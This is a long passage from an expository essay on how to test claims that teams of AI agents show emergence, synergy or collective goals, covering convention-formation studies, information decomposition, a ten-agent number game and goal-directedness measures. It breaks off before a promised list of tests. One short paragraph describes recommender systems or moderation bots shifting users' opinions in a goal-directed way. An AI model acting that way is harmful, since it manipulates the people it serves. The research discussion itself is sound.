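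Later work partly reconciled the two sides. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2026), who trained 200 to 250 small models of each size from different random starting points. Near the critical size, the models mostly either learned the task or failed, even on a continuous measure. The jump was therefore real in individual models, although the proportion of models that learned the task rose smoothly with size. This suggests that the 2023 argument was right about some jumps but doesn't apply to all of them.

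The same arithmetic applies to a team. Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any step fails. If better instructions raise each agent's success rate per step from 80% to 95%, the team's success rate rises from 11% to 60%. Each agent has only become more reliable, but an observer who looked only at finished jobs might think the team had become something new.

### Four requirements for a testable claim

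These disputes suggest four requirements for a claim that something has emerged in a team of AI agents:

1. The researchers fix the components and the boundary before they look at the results.
2. They name the macro variable, the quantity describing the whole system that the claim is about.
3. They compare the system with a null model, a version without the interaction under test.
4. They say what result would refute the claim.

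Fixing the boundary prevents researchers from moving the release script in or out of the team to suit the result. Naming the macro variable prevents them from trying several measures and reporting only the one that shows a jump. The null model specifies what "the sum of the parts" means, which Nagel complained was unclear. The last requirement is necessary because a claim can meet the other three and still be so vague that any difference from the null model would confirm it.

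### Testing the claim of collective bias

The word-matching experiments in which whole populations settled on one word are a good test case. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) claims that a population can favour one word even if its members individually favour none. The main setup used 24 copies of a model, each with a memory of five interactions. In the simplest version, the agents chose between the letters Q and M.

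The macro variable is clearly defined as the share of runs in which the population settled on each letter. Roughly equal wins for the letters would have refuted the claim. An unbiased population would have only about a 4% chance of settling on the same letter in 27 or more of 40 runs.

For comparison, the researchers used a standard mathematical model called the naming game, in which unbiased agents make each word equally likely to win. They also tested agents with empty memories, which had not yet interacted. One of the language models, Llama 3.1, chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 such tests, which is consistent with a fair coin. A good study of this kind needs both comparisons, because the empty-memory test removes the interaction, while the naming game keeps the interaction and removes whatever is peculiar to language models.

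The first requirement is the most problematic because the claim depends on what counts as one agent. If an agent is a model with an empty memory, Llama 3.1 was unbiased. But an agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. So a single agent treats the letters differently once it has certain memories, and an engineer could discover this by giving it invented memories.

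Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, did something similar on a large scale. They recorded how each of four models responded to every possible memory, and used the records to simulate whole populations. The results closely matched those from live models. This supports the claim that interaction produces the bias, because the agents acquire their memories by interacting. But it also supports Rupert, since the members' dispositions and the pairing rule explain the outcome without appeal to any state of the population itself.

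Other critics dispute that the conventions emerged at all. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models may have been reproducing material about such games from their training data. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful move as the best strategy. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the program's rule for updating words after a match made agreement trivial.

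*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), written by the original researchers, points out that when questioned, the models answered as if they were playing against a single partner. If every agent had stuck to the first word that worked, different pairs would have settled on different words, and the population would never have agreed. The reply adds that some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned an established word for another without outside pressure, which agents that simply repeated a successful move would not do.

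The criticism is stronger against the claim about agreement than against the claim about bias. Even training on every paper about coordination games would give a model no reason to prefer M to Q, and an updating rule that treats all words alike cannot favour either. Both sides could argue about what each explanation predicted because the researchers had named a macro variable.

A claim that the population was an *agent* would need a different macro variable. A preference for M, even one that returns after a disturbance, may be no more a goal than floating magnets' tendency to settle into rings. To test for a goal, researchers would have to block the population's usual route to agreement on M and see whether the population reached it another way.

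## Testing whether the whole carries information its parts lack

Information theory gives "the sum of the parts" an exact meaning that researchers can apply to a team of AI agents. They compare what can be learned about an outcome from each agent separately with what can be learned from all the agents together. If some information is available only from the agents together, the whole carries information that its parts lack.

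The basic quantity is *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The roll of a fair die has about 2.58 bits of uncertainty. Learning that the number is even leaves three possibilities, or about 1.58 bits, so it gives exactly one bit of information about the roll. Mutual information is zero only when two things are independent.

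Mutual information measures how much several sources together reveal about something, but not how that information is distributed among them. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two letters. If one letter contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, a reader needs both to learn any of the message. If both letters contain the same message in plain text, either one is enough. The mutual information between the pair of letters and the message is the same in both cases.

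### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to tell such cases apart, known as partial information decomposition. With two sources, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and a target *Y*, it divides the total information into four parts:

*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

The left side is the mutual information between the target and the two sources taken together. Red is redundant information, which each source gives on its own. Un₁ is unique information, which only the first source gives, and Un₂ is the same for the second. Syn is synergistic information, which the sources give only together. The first source alone gives Red + Un₁, and the second alone gives Red + Un₂.

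Two simple cases show the extremes. In the first, *Y* records whether two fair coins landed differently (the exclusive-or of the coins). In the second, both sources are copies of a single fair coin, and *Y* records how that coin landed.

| Information about *Y*, in bits | Exclusive-or of two coins | Two copies of one coin |
|---|---|---|
| From the first source alone | 0 | 1 |
| From the second source alone | 0 | 1 |
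| From both together | 1 | 1 |
| Redundant | 0 | 1 |
| Unique to either source | 0 | 0 |
| Synergistic | 1 | 0 |

With the exclusive-or, seeing one coin leaves the chance that the coins differ at 50%, so Red + Un₁ and Red + Un₂ are both zero. If no part can be negative, Red, Un₁ and Un₂ must each be zero, and the whole bit is synergy. With the copies, either source gives the full bit, so the other source and the pair add nothing.

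Most cases are less clear. Suppose two AI reviewers each approve a program half the time, independently of each other, and the team releases it only if both approve. The two votes together give 0.81 bits of information about the release, and each vote alone gives 0.31. If the information from one vote is not at all redundant with the information from the other, the synergy is 0.81 − 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.19 bits. If it is entirely redundant, the synergy is 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.50 bits.

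The three equations have four unknowns, so they aren't enough to determine which of these answers is right. A researcher has to add a definition of redundancy or synergy. Riedl and Rosas work through one that defines synergy as the most someone could reveal about the release without revealing anything about either vote by itself. The most informative announcement under that restriction is whether the votes agreed, which gives 0.31 bits about the release.

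### Three tests of emergence

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas proposed that researchers call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. They describe three tests that build on *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) and a later review, *Greater than the parts* (2021).

All three tests measure how well the present state of a system predicts its future. Suppose a machine replaces a row of coins with a new random row every second, but nearly always keeps an even number of heads even and an odd number odd. No single coin predicts anything about the next row, but whether the current number of heads is even predicts very well whether the next number will be. Anyone who knew the state of every coin could make the same prediction, so nothing about it is strongly emergent.

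The first test, *emergence capacity*, needs no macro variable. For each pair of agents, a researcher measures the synergistic information that their current actions provide about the next actions of both. The team's score is the median over all pairs. The test can therefore detect synergy between two agents, but not synergy that appears only among three or more.

In the second test, the *unique information criterion*, the researcher specifies a macro variable and checks whether it gives information about the system's future that no single part gives. Riedl and Rosas consider this the most rigorous test. It also needs the most data, because the researcher must estimate statistics for all the parts at once, and a short record of ten agents is not enough to do this accurately.

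The third test is the *practical criterion*. If *V* is the macro variable and *X*₁ to *X*ₙ are the parts, the score is:

Ψ = *I*(*V* now; *V* later) − [*I*(*X*₁ now; *V* later) + … + *I*(*X*ₙ now; *V* later)]

The reasoning is the same as for the lower estimate for the two reviewers. The score is the information *V* carries about its own future, minus the information each part alone carries about that future. If *V* depends only on the parts and the score is positive, some of the information must be synergistic.

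A negative score is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts redundant information once for every part that has it. Suppose ten agents each hold one shared bit and one private random bit, and *V* consists of the shared bit and whether an even number of the private bits are 1. If both stay the same from one round to the next, *V* provides two bits of information about its own future. Each agent alone provides only the shared bit. The score is 2 − 10 = −8, even though the team has one bit of synergy.

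Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* by adding the repeated information back in steps. In the example, the formula subtracts the shared bit ten times instead of once, so their first correction adds nine bits and gives the right answer, 1. However, the researcher must again choose a definition of redundancy, which the simple score avoids.

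### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl used the first and third tests in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Ten agents each proposed a whole number from 0 to 50, and their numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

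The game is hard for agents that all think alike. If the target is 123 and all ten agents guess 12, the total is 120, which is too low. If they all move to 13, the total is 130, which is too high, and they can keep swinging between the two. To reach 123, the agents have to make different guesses, such as three guessing 13 and seven guessing 12. Groups of people reliably solve the game by settling into different roles.

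Riedl randomly assigned each group of agents one of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and included an instruction to start by guessing the middle of the remaining range. The persona prompt added a character for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and added instructions to consider what the other agents might guess, what roles they might be playing, and how to complement them.

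The main experiment had 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents for each prompt, 600 in all. Riedl measured how far each agent's guess was from an equal share of the target, and used the group's total error as the macro variable. Because the games were short, Riedl sorted the values of each quantity into just two categories, high and low.

For a null model, Riedl shuffled the records of the games. One kind of shuffle reordered short blocks of rounds, which kept the guesses from each round together but broke longer-term connections. Another swapped guesses among the agents within a round, so no agent kept a consistent identity. Riedl also removed gradual trends from the data and, as a separate baseline, simulated a team of simple programs that always guess the middle of the range. Those programs receive the same kind of feedback, so this baseline keeps the feedback loop but removes whatever the language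 models add to it.

In the table, *p* is the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong if there were no effect. The first and third rows use scores that Riedl corrected with the shuffled games.

| Result for GPT-4.1 | Plain | Personas | Personas and considering others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion: typical score above zero | *p* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | *p* = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | *p* = 0.02 |
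| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Sets of three agents predict the next group error | *p* = 0.97 | *p* = 0.85 | *p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Instructing agents to consider others made their behaviour a better predictor of the group's next result. Groups given this instruction also most often had agents with stable individual tendencies, such as always guessing a little high. Yet these groups showed the least evidence of synergy on both tests. When Riedl checked whether three agents predicted the group error better than the best two of them, adding the third did not improve the prediction. The groups that looked most like integrated teams were therefore predictable largely because their agents' behaviour carried overlapping information.

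The practical criterion also provides little evidence about any single game. Only about 3.5% of individual games passed at the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The pooled result is significant because many games showed a slight effect in the same direction. It supports a claim about such groups in general, but an engineer could not use it to decide whether one particular team had become a collective.

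Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Because successful games end early and leave less time for coordination to develop, Riedl used only the first ten rounds to compare synergy with success. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but groups with more of both did better (*p* = 0.014). This fits the idea that a team needs a common direction as well as different roles. The third prompt may also have improved performance by increasing synergy, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.053).

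### How well the result holds up

Sorting guesses into two categories discards detail, so information that an agent's exact guess contained may appear to belong only to the group. To check for this, Riedl repeated the analysis with three categories. The practical criterion still gave positive results for all three prompts, but the pairwise test was less stable. After Riedl removed gradual trends, the plain and persona groups passed, but the groups that considered others failed (*p* = 0.99). Against the baseline of simple programs, only the groups that considered others passed (*p* = 0.025).

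Riedl regards the baseline as the stricter test because it rules out synergy that any team following the feedback would have. This is reasonable, but when changing the null model reverses which groups pass, the safest conclusion is that the pairwise synergy is weak or hard to measure in games this short. In a further check using only the first ten rounds, the practical criterion was also significant only for the groups that considered others (*p* = 0.028).

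Riedl ran 100 more groups per prompt with each of four other models. All four showed synergy on the pooled pairwise test, but only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 passed the pooled practical criterion. Gemini 2.0 Flash and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did not. Llama 3.1 8B won only 5.5% to 14% of its games, depending on the prompt, while the other three won 51% to 75%. All of these models are now well behind the best ones.

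Unusually, a Qwen3 agent that was told 8 was too low and 9 too high would reread the instructions again and again, looking for a whole number between them. It did not work out that the other agents' guesses had changed. Some agents recognised that this might be happening but still could not settle on an answer. Riedl had to add a line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered more than once.

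Riedl did not detect any effect of which personas a group contained, or how varied they were, on its success or synergy. Having any persona to stay consistent with may have been enough to make an agent behave differently from its neighbours.

### What the game leaves open

The agents never communicated and affected one another only through the total. The experiment shows that agents can develop complementary behaviour with very little contact, but it provides little evidence about negotiation. Teams that exchange plans and promises might behave quite differently.

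Riedl also instructed every agent to help the group reach the mystery number, so each member already had the aim one might attribute to the team. Some of the agents' written reasoning explains the coordination without referring to a group mind. One agent noted that if others chose 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely." Rupert could reasonably say that ten agents with thoughts like this are enough to explain what the group did.

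Riedl acknowledges not having tested whether a team does better than a lone agent. On this task it probably would not, because a single agent that could choose the total itself would find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range. The difficulty comes entirely from dividing the choice among ten agents that cannot see one another. Synergy here means that the agents partly overcame this difficulty, not that they gained an ability one agent would lack.

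The study meets most of the requirements for a testable claim, since it fixes the parts, names the macro variable and compares the results with null models. A useful next step would be to give each agent feedback recorded from another group's game. This feedback would be equally realistic, but the agents could no longer affect it, so any remaining synergy could not come from their interaction.

### Synergy inside a single model

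Synergy can occur inside individual language models as well as in teams. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) examines synergy between the parts of a model, mostly attention heads, which are small units that control how much each earlier piece of text influences the next step. The researchers recorded how strongly each head responded while a model wrote 100 tokens, or pieces of words, in reply to prompts on subjects such as grammar, arithmetic, common sense and emotions. They then measured the lasting synergy and redundancy between every pair of heads.

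Heads in the models' middle layers had mostly synergistic relations, while those near the input and output had mostly redundant ones. The pattern appeared in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and also in a DeepSeek model, where the researchers compared specialised modules called experts instead of heads. In Pythia-1B, whose developers saved copies throughout training, the pattern was absent at first and emerged gradually, so it comes from learning and not simply from the architecture.

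The researchers also found that switching off the most synergistic heads changed a model's output more than switching off heads at random. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads hurt performance on mathematics problems more than adding it to the most redundant quarter. When they used reinforcement learning to train only half the heads of a small mathematics model, the model improved most if they chose the most synergistic half. When they trained it on worked examples instead, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

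These interventions provide stronger evidence than a correlation would. But the method covers only pairs, and it records how strongly a head responds but not the content of its response. It also leaves out the models' feed-forward layers, which may store much of their factual knowledge.

The finding makes it harder to contrast a single model, as a unified agent, with a team, as a mere collection. A single model is also a collection of parts, and by this measure its parts depend on one another in the way that emergence is supposed to require. Someone sympathetic to system-level agency could argue that synergy is what unites the parts of an ordinary agent, so a team with enough synergy might be an agent too. A sceptic could answer that synergy is too common to identify agents if it appears between attention heads, between agents and between tossed coins. Neither side can settle the matter by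 comparing amounts of synergy, because the size of a synergy score depends on how the researcher chose and measured the parts.

### Rival definitions of redundancy

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to partial information decomposition and find no consensus on which is best. This disagreement directly affects Riedl's pairwise test. Suppose two independent agents each repeat their own random choice of "high" or "low". Each agent's current choice gives one bit about what the pair will do next, and the two together give two bits. Since the agents are independent, one would expect all of this to be unique information.

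Williams and Beer's measure instead attributes one bit of synergy to the two strangers with stable habits. For each possible outcome, it takes the smallest amount of information that any source provides, then averages over the outcomes. Both agents always provide one bit, so the measure counts one bit as redundant, even though they provide *different* bits. The equation then leaves nothing for unique information and one bit for synergy (2 = 1 + 0 + 0 + 1).

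Riedl used this measure in the emergence-capacity test, with both agents' next guesses as the target. As a check, Riedl used an alternative that takes the smaller of the two agents' total mutual information with the target, but it makes the same mistake in this example. The shuffled games give some protection, because the corrected score counts only synergy beyond what they contain. But shuffling the rounds also disrupts each agent's habits, so habits could still account for part of the corrected score. Riedl and Rosas now advise researchers to check their results with a second measure, from a different family, that can give a different result.

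A better definition cannot remove every problem. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that three attractive requirements conflict:

1. Redundancy obeys Williams and Beer's basic rules, for example that adding another source never increases it.
2. No part of the decomposition is negative.
3. If the target is simply a copy of two sources, their redundancy equals the mutual information between them.

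A system of three coins shows why. Two fair coins are tossed, and a third is set to heads if they differ and tails if they match. The target is all three coins. Any two coins determine the third, so the target contains only two bits. No two coins share any information, but each coin shares one bit with the other two together. The requirements make these three shared bits separate parts of the decomposition. Since no part can be negative, the parts must add up to at least three bits, but the target contains only two.

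Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that some of these requirements are incompatible, but say that many of the measures agree in practical cases. They recommend choosing a measure to suit the data and the problem. The dispute affects the practical criterion less, because a positive score implies synergy under any definition with a few basic properties. The small positive scores in Riedl's experiment are therefore probably better evidence than the larger percentages from the pairwise test.

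### Choosing the parts and the outcome

The number of parts in a decomposition grows rapidly with the number of sources. Two sources give four parts, three give 18, four give 166, and six give nearly eight million. Riedl and Rosas consider the full calculation intractable for six or more sources, so nobody can fully decompose the behaviour of even a ten-agent team. Studying pairs of agents is more practical, but it can miss all the information the agents carry together. For example, if a result depends on whether an even number of three agents voted yes, and the agents vote at random, no pair of votes gives any information about the result.

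The answer also depends on how a researcher divides the system into parts. If the sources in the exclusive-or example are the first coin and a note recording whether the two coins differ, the note alone gives the whole bit and there is no synergy. Yet the first coin and the note together contain the same information as the two coins. Rosas and colleagues accept that emergence in their theory is always relative to a choice of parts. In a team, the agents are a natural choice. If they also write to a shared file, a researcher who counts the file as a part may find less synergy than one who leaves it out.

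The choice of macro variable can matter just as much. Riedl tried the group's error and a statistical summary of the agents' main shared pattern of variation, and found signs of emergence with both. But a researcher who tried enough variables could probably find one that shows signs of emergence in almost any team. Riedl and Rosas therefore ask researchers to report how they chose the parts, the outcome and the time interval, and to give at least one alternative for each. They also ask researchers to check that their software gives the right answers for known cases such as the exclusive-or.

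### Synergy without goals

Even a perfect measure of synergy would not measure agency, because systems with and without goals can both pass the test. Rosas and colleagues applied the practical criterion to the Game of Life by launching pairs of moving patterns at each other on a grid of 225 cells. The macro variable was which kinds of pattern were present, and the score was clearly positive, at 0.58, although the patterns have no goals. A simulated flock of ten birds also passed, provided that the birds' tendency to avoid one another was neither too weak nor too strong. So did the brain activity of a macaque, which certainly has goals, as it reached for something. The macro variable in that test was the position of the macaque's wrist, as predicted from 64 electrodes.

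Synergy can arise in ordinary ways. Riedl and Rosas discuss an experiment in which people answered questions alone and then with an AI model. People improved even on questions the model could not answer by itself, which Riedl and Rosas take as evidence of synergy. They also count it as synergy when the model merely reminds someone of a fact, because the answer appears only when the two interact. That may fit the definition, but such a reminder does not make the person and the model one agent.

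A low score does not rule out agency either. If every member of a team keeps a full copy of the team's plan, the plan is redundant information, because anyone could learn it from any member. Yet a lasting group agent would need a shared record like this.

An exclusive-or gate in a computer chip is the clearest example of synergy. When its two inputs are random and independent, all the information they give about its output is synergistic. But the gate does not represent its surroundings or prefer one output to another. If someone connected its output to a switch that cut its power, it would compute the same function until the power went off. Showing that a team of agents differs from the gate in this respect requires a test for goals.

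## Testing whether the whole pursues a goal

A room can settle at a temperature that matches neither of the devices controlling it. Suppose a heater pushes the temperature towards 22 degrees and a cooler pushes it towards 20, each in proportion to how far the room is from its own setting. If the heater has strength *h* and the cooler has strength *c*, the temperature *T* settles where the two pushes cancel:

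*h*(22 − *T*) = *c*(*T* − 20)

If the two are equally strong, the room settles at 21 degrees, halfway between their settings. If someone opens the door for a minute on a cold day, the temperature drops and then climbs back to 21. An observer could easily conclude that the pair has a goal of 21 degrees.

But if someone doubles the heater's strength, the room settles at 21.33 and stays there. Nothing in the room measures the distance from 21, so nothing corrects the change. Similarly, if a steady draught cools the room as hard as the cooler does when the room is one degree too warm, the room settles at 20.5 with the original heater and cooler. The room settled at 21 before because the heater and cooler balanced there, much as a ball comes to rest between two springs.

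Suppose the system also has a controller that reads a thermometer and adjusts the heater until the reading is 21. Doubling the heater's strength warms the room for a while, and then the controller turns the heater down. This larger system does hold the temperature at 21, although one of its parts does all the correcting. To tell the two systems apart, we have to make a more lasting change than opening a door and see whether the temperature returns to 21.

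### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining an agent as something that would choose its actions differently if those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as a plumber could. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would be the same size, whereas a plumber would look for a bigger one.

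The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends 75% of the time and slides the other way 25% of the time. Trying to go right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and trying to go left gets it 30% of the time.

An experimenter can change how the world works and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese starts going left. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, that mouse should also switch sides. Moving the cheese once, without warning, would not be a fair test, because even a mouse that wants cheese could not have known about the move.

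These experiments show that the mouse adapts, but not whether it wants the cheese or just likes the right-hand square. To find out, the experimenter can make the cheese equally likely to be wherever the mouse goes. A mouse that cares only about cheese then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. If the mouse still adjusts its steps to reach the right-hand square, it values the square for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues use this method to distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants only as a means to something else.

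The heater and cooler fail the test because neither device can detect when its effect on the room has reversed. The thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a boiler fails for the same reason. The controller would also fail, since it would keep turning up a heater that now cooled the room. A system can therefore hold a temperature against disturbances without being an agent in this sense or having the functional agency that Miehling and colleagues derived from it.

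Kenton and colleagues point out that the answer can change if we include the process that created the system. A thermostat cannot adapt to a miswired heater, but designers who knew about the wiring would have built a different thermostat. A program trained by reinforcement learning usually stops adapting once training ends, so by their definition the training process is an agent and the finished program generally is not. An AI team may depend on an engineer who rewrites its instructions whenever it fails, in which case much of the adapting happens outside the team.

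The definition can also reveal goals that designers did not intend. One proposal for safer recommendation systems was to reward them for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that they would have no reason to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that engineers often build such models from data on past clicks. If recommendations began to affect opinions differently, the predictions would change, and so would the system's choices, so the system would be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. The same check would help with a group of moderation bots that shifts users' politics. The shift is a side effect if the bots would make the same choices however posts affected opinion.

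### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The causal definition is binary, but goal-directedness seems to come in degrees. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by assuming it acts at random.

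To calculate the score, a researcher chooses the decisions to explain and a utility function that might explain them. The next step is to allow for clumsy agents as well as perfect ones. For each level of success that is possible, the researcher finds the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. The researcher then picks whichever of these policies, π\*, best predicts what the system actually does. For a single decision *D* with *n* options, the score is:

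score = average of [log π\*(*D*) − log(1/*n*)]

For example, suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-predicting policy also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. Guessing at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

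MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero if a system acts completely at random or cannot affect the goal. The score doesn't depend on the scale of the utility function. Oddly, a mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69. The researchers accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, though they note that the score could be made negative in such cases.

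When the goal is unknown, a researcher can search a whole class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested both this search and scoring against a known goal on a small grid where an agent has to reach a target without going over a cliff. When they widened the target from one square to four, an optimal agent's score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since hitting a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The search still found a utility function that scored about 35. The agent always headed for the nearest squares, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than the one the researchers had rewarded.

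This matters for AI teams because people often give them easy goals. If almost any team of competent agents would produce a working program, producing one is poor evidence that the team was pursuing that goal. Repeatedly meeting an unusual target is much better evidence.

A high score can also be uninformative. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation counts as perfectly "directed" towards its own actions, so it would be pointless to score a language model on whether it aims to write the words it writes. The score covers only the conditions in which researchers observed the system. "The pair wants 21 degrees" predicts the temperature well only while the heater and cooler are equally strong and there is no steady draught. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour under interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the observed behaviour.

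Later work has tried to separate goals from ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses subtasks to find out what a model can do, then measures how far the model uses those abilities towards a larger goal. A model that could take many measurements to get an accurate estimate, but takes only one, is capable but not very goal-directed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changes an agent's environment in controlled ways and also looks for traces of the goal inside the model. The goals of an AI team may be easier to inspect, because the team often writes its plans in a file that anyone can read.

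### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such measures cannot be objective because they show only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that goals can always be made more precise. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any piece, or just something to eat, and it would make the same run in each case.

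Experiments can reduce this difficulty. Swapping the cheese for bread separates two of the candidate goals, and moving the original piece while leaving another in its place separates two more. No series of experiments will exclude every possible goal, but we only need to exclude those that would lead to different behaviour in situations we care about.

Rajcic and Søgaard's other main objection, which applies directly to groups, is that the calculations agents must make about each other become intractable as the number of possible decisions grows. Suppose two mice smell the same cheese and each can see what the other does. If one moves away, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first mouse thinks the second will do. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of several agents,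 instead of starting from goals inside each one.

A researcher could avoid some of this by treating the team as one decision-maker whose action is the combination of its members' actions. But ten agents with two options each have 1,024 joint actions at every step, and language models have far more than two options. In practice, the researcher would have to score a few summary decisions, such as whether the team releases a program, which would lose some detail.

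### Treating a group as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues note that earlier work on causal definitions and measures of agency did not formally cover collectives. Their test is whether a simple model that replaces the group with one agent correctly predicts what the group does when something changes.

The researchers tried it on five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens of each country voted on how much it should pollute, and the combined pollution affected everyone. The researchers changed how much individual citizens valued pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They then trained a neural network to translate those changes into a change in the country's preferences, and predicted each country's pollution as if it were a single agent responding to the other four. They compared these predictions with a baseline that always predicted the original pollution level.

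| Voting method | How a country decides | Error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country maximises the total | 95.0% lower |
| Median | The country adopts the middle vote | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | One randomly chosen citizen's preferences decide | 9.3% higher |

The result for the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method was guaranteed in principle, because adding up the citizens' utility functions gives another function of the same form. The success of median voting is more interesting, because nothing guaranteed that a middle vote would behave like one agent's choice. The random dictator method fails even though the country acts on a single set of preferences on each draw, because nobody can predict whose preferences those will be.

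The test allows a country's goal to change whenever its citizens' preferences do. It therefore tests whether the group acts like one agent at a given moment, and a group could pass without keeping any goal over time. We could also describe the heater and cooler as one agent that minimises *h*(22 − *T*)² + *c*(*T* − 20)², because the room settles at the temperature that minimises this sum when there is no draught. The description correctly predicts both 21 and 21.33, but it fails when the draught starts. An agent that was free to choose the temperature would still choose 21, while the pair settles at 20.5.

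A group can also fail the test when its members share a goal. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and always receive the same reward. They get 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. Two coding agents might face this choice between an old file format and a better new one. If both use the old format, neither gains by switching alone, so they can stay with it indefinitely. A single agent controlling both choices would immediately switch both to the new format.

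The pair does count as one agent if each member chooses assuming that the other will adapt to its choice. Their goals are identical in both cases, so the difference lies in how they reason about each other. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm for finding agents doesn't detect this difference, because it merges any agents that have the same utility. It therefore counts a human and a robot assistant as one agent even when the robot doesn't know what the human prefers. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a flaw to be fixed.

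### Changing one's own rules

The tests so far look at behaviour. Kagan and colleagues think behaviour can mislead, and look instead at how a system turns inputs into outputs. If *I* is the input, *R* is the response and *F* is the rule connecting them, their three classes have these equations (leaving out random noise):

- **Class I:** *R* = *αI*. The scale *α* doesn't depend on the input.
- **Class II:** *R* = *F*(*I*). *F* stays the same, although the system can remember past inputs.
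- **Class III:** *R*ₜ = *F*ₜ(*I*ₜ), and *F*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*F*ₜ, *R*ₜ). Each response can change the rule for the next one.

Kagan and colleagues illustrate the difference between Class II and Class III with a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has already received. An ordinary memristor has a memory, but the law that governs it is fixed, so it belongs to Class II. They simulated a second version that slowly adjusted its own sensitivity according to its recent activity. When they applied the same wave repeatedly, a graph of the ordinary memristor's current against its voltage traced the same loop each time. The adaptive version's loop gradually drifted, which put it in Class III.

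Whether a team of AI reviewers with fixed weights and a shared file belongs to Class III depends on what the file contains. If it contains only facts, such as "release 14 failed", the team resembles the ordinary memristor, which has a memory and a fixed way of using it. But if the reviewers write "reject any release that we cannot withdraw" after a bad release and follow this from then on, they respond differently to the same program because of a rule the team itself wrote.

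The team's rule can count as having changed even though fixed weights determine how the models respond to whatever the file contains. The adaptive memristor's sensitivity also changes according to fixed equations, and every Class III system has a *G* of this kind. If the memristor qualifies, the team should too, provided that the file is inside the boundary and that the reviewers, not an engineer, wrote the new rule. An engineer can check where the change is stored by restoring last month's copy of the file and seeing whether last month's decisions return.

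Fitting the equations for Class III is necessary for agency but not sufficient. A heater that wears out a little every time it runs would fit them, since its own activity changes how it responds, but the wear serves no purpose. For a team, it is more useful to test whether the changes in its rules help it keep reaching the same goal.

### An intervention test for AI teams

These ideas can be combined into a test for an AI team that has agreed on a goal. Suppose one coding agent wants a program to respond in 100 milliseconds, and another prefers plain code that takes 300. They agree on 200 and write this down. The program then responds in about 200 milliseconds for a month, which could be a goal or could be the point where their efforts happen to cancel. An engineer could try four changes:

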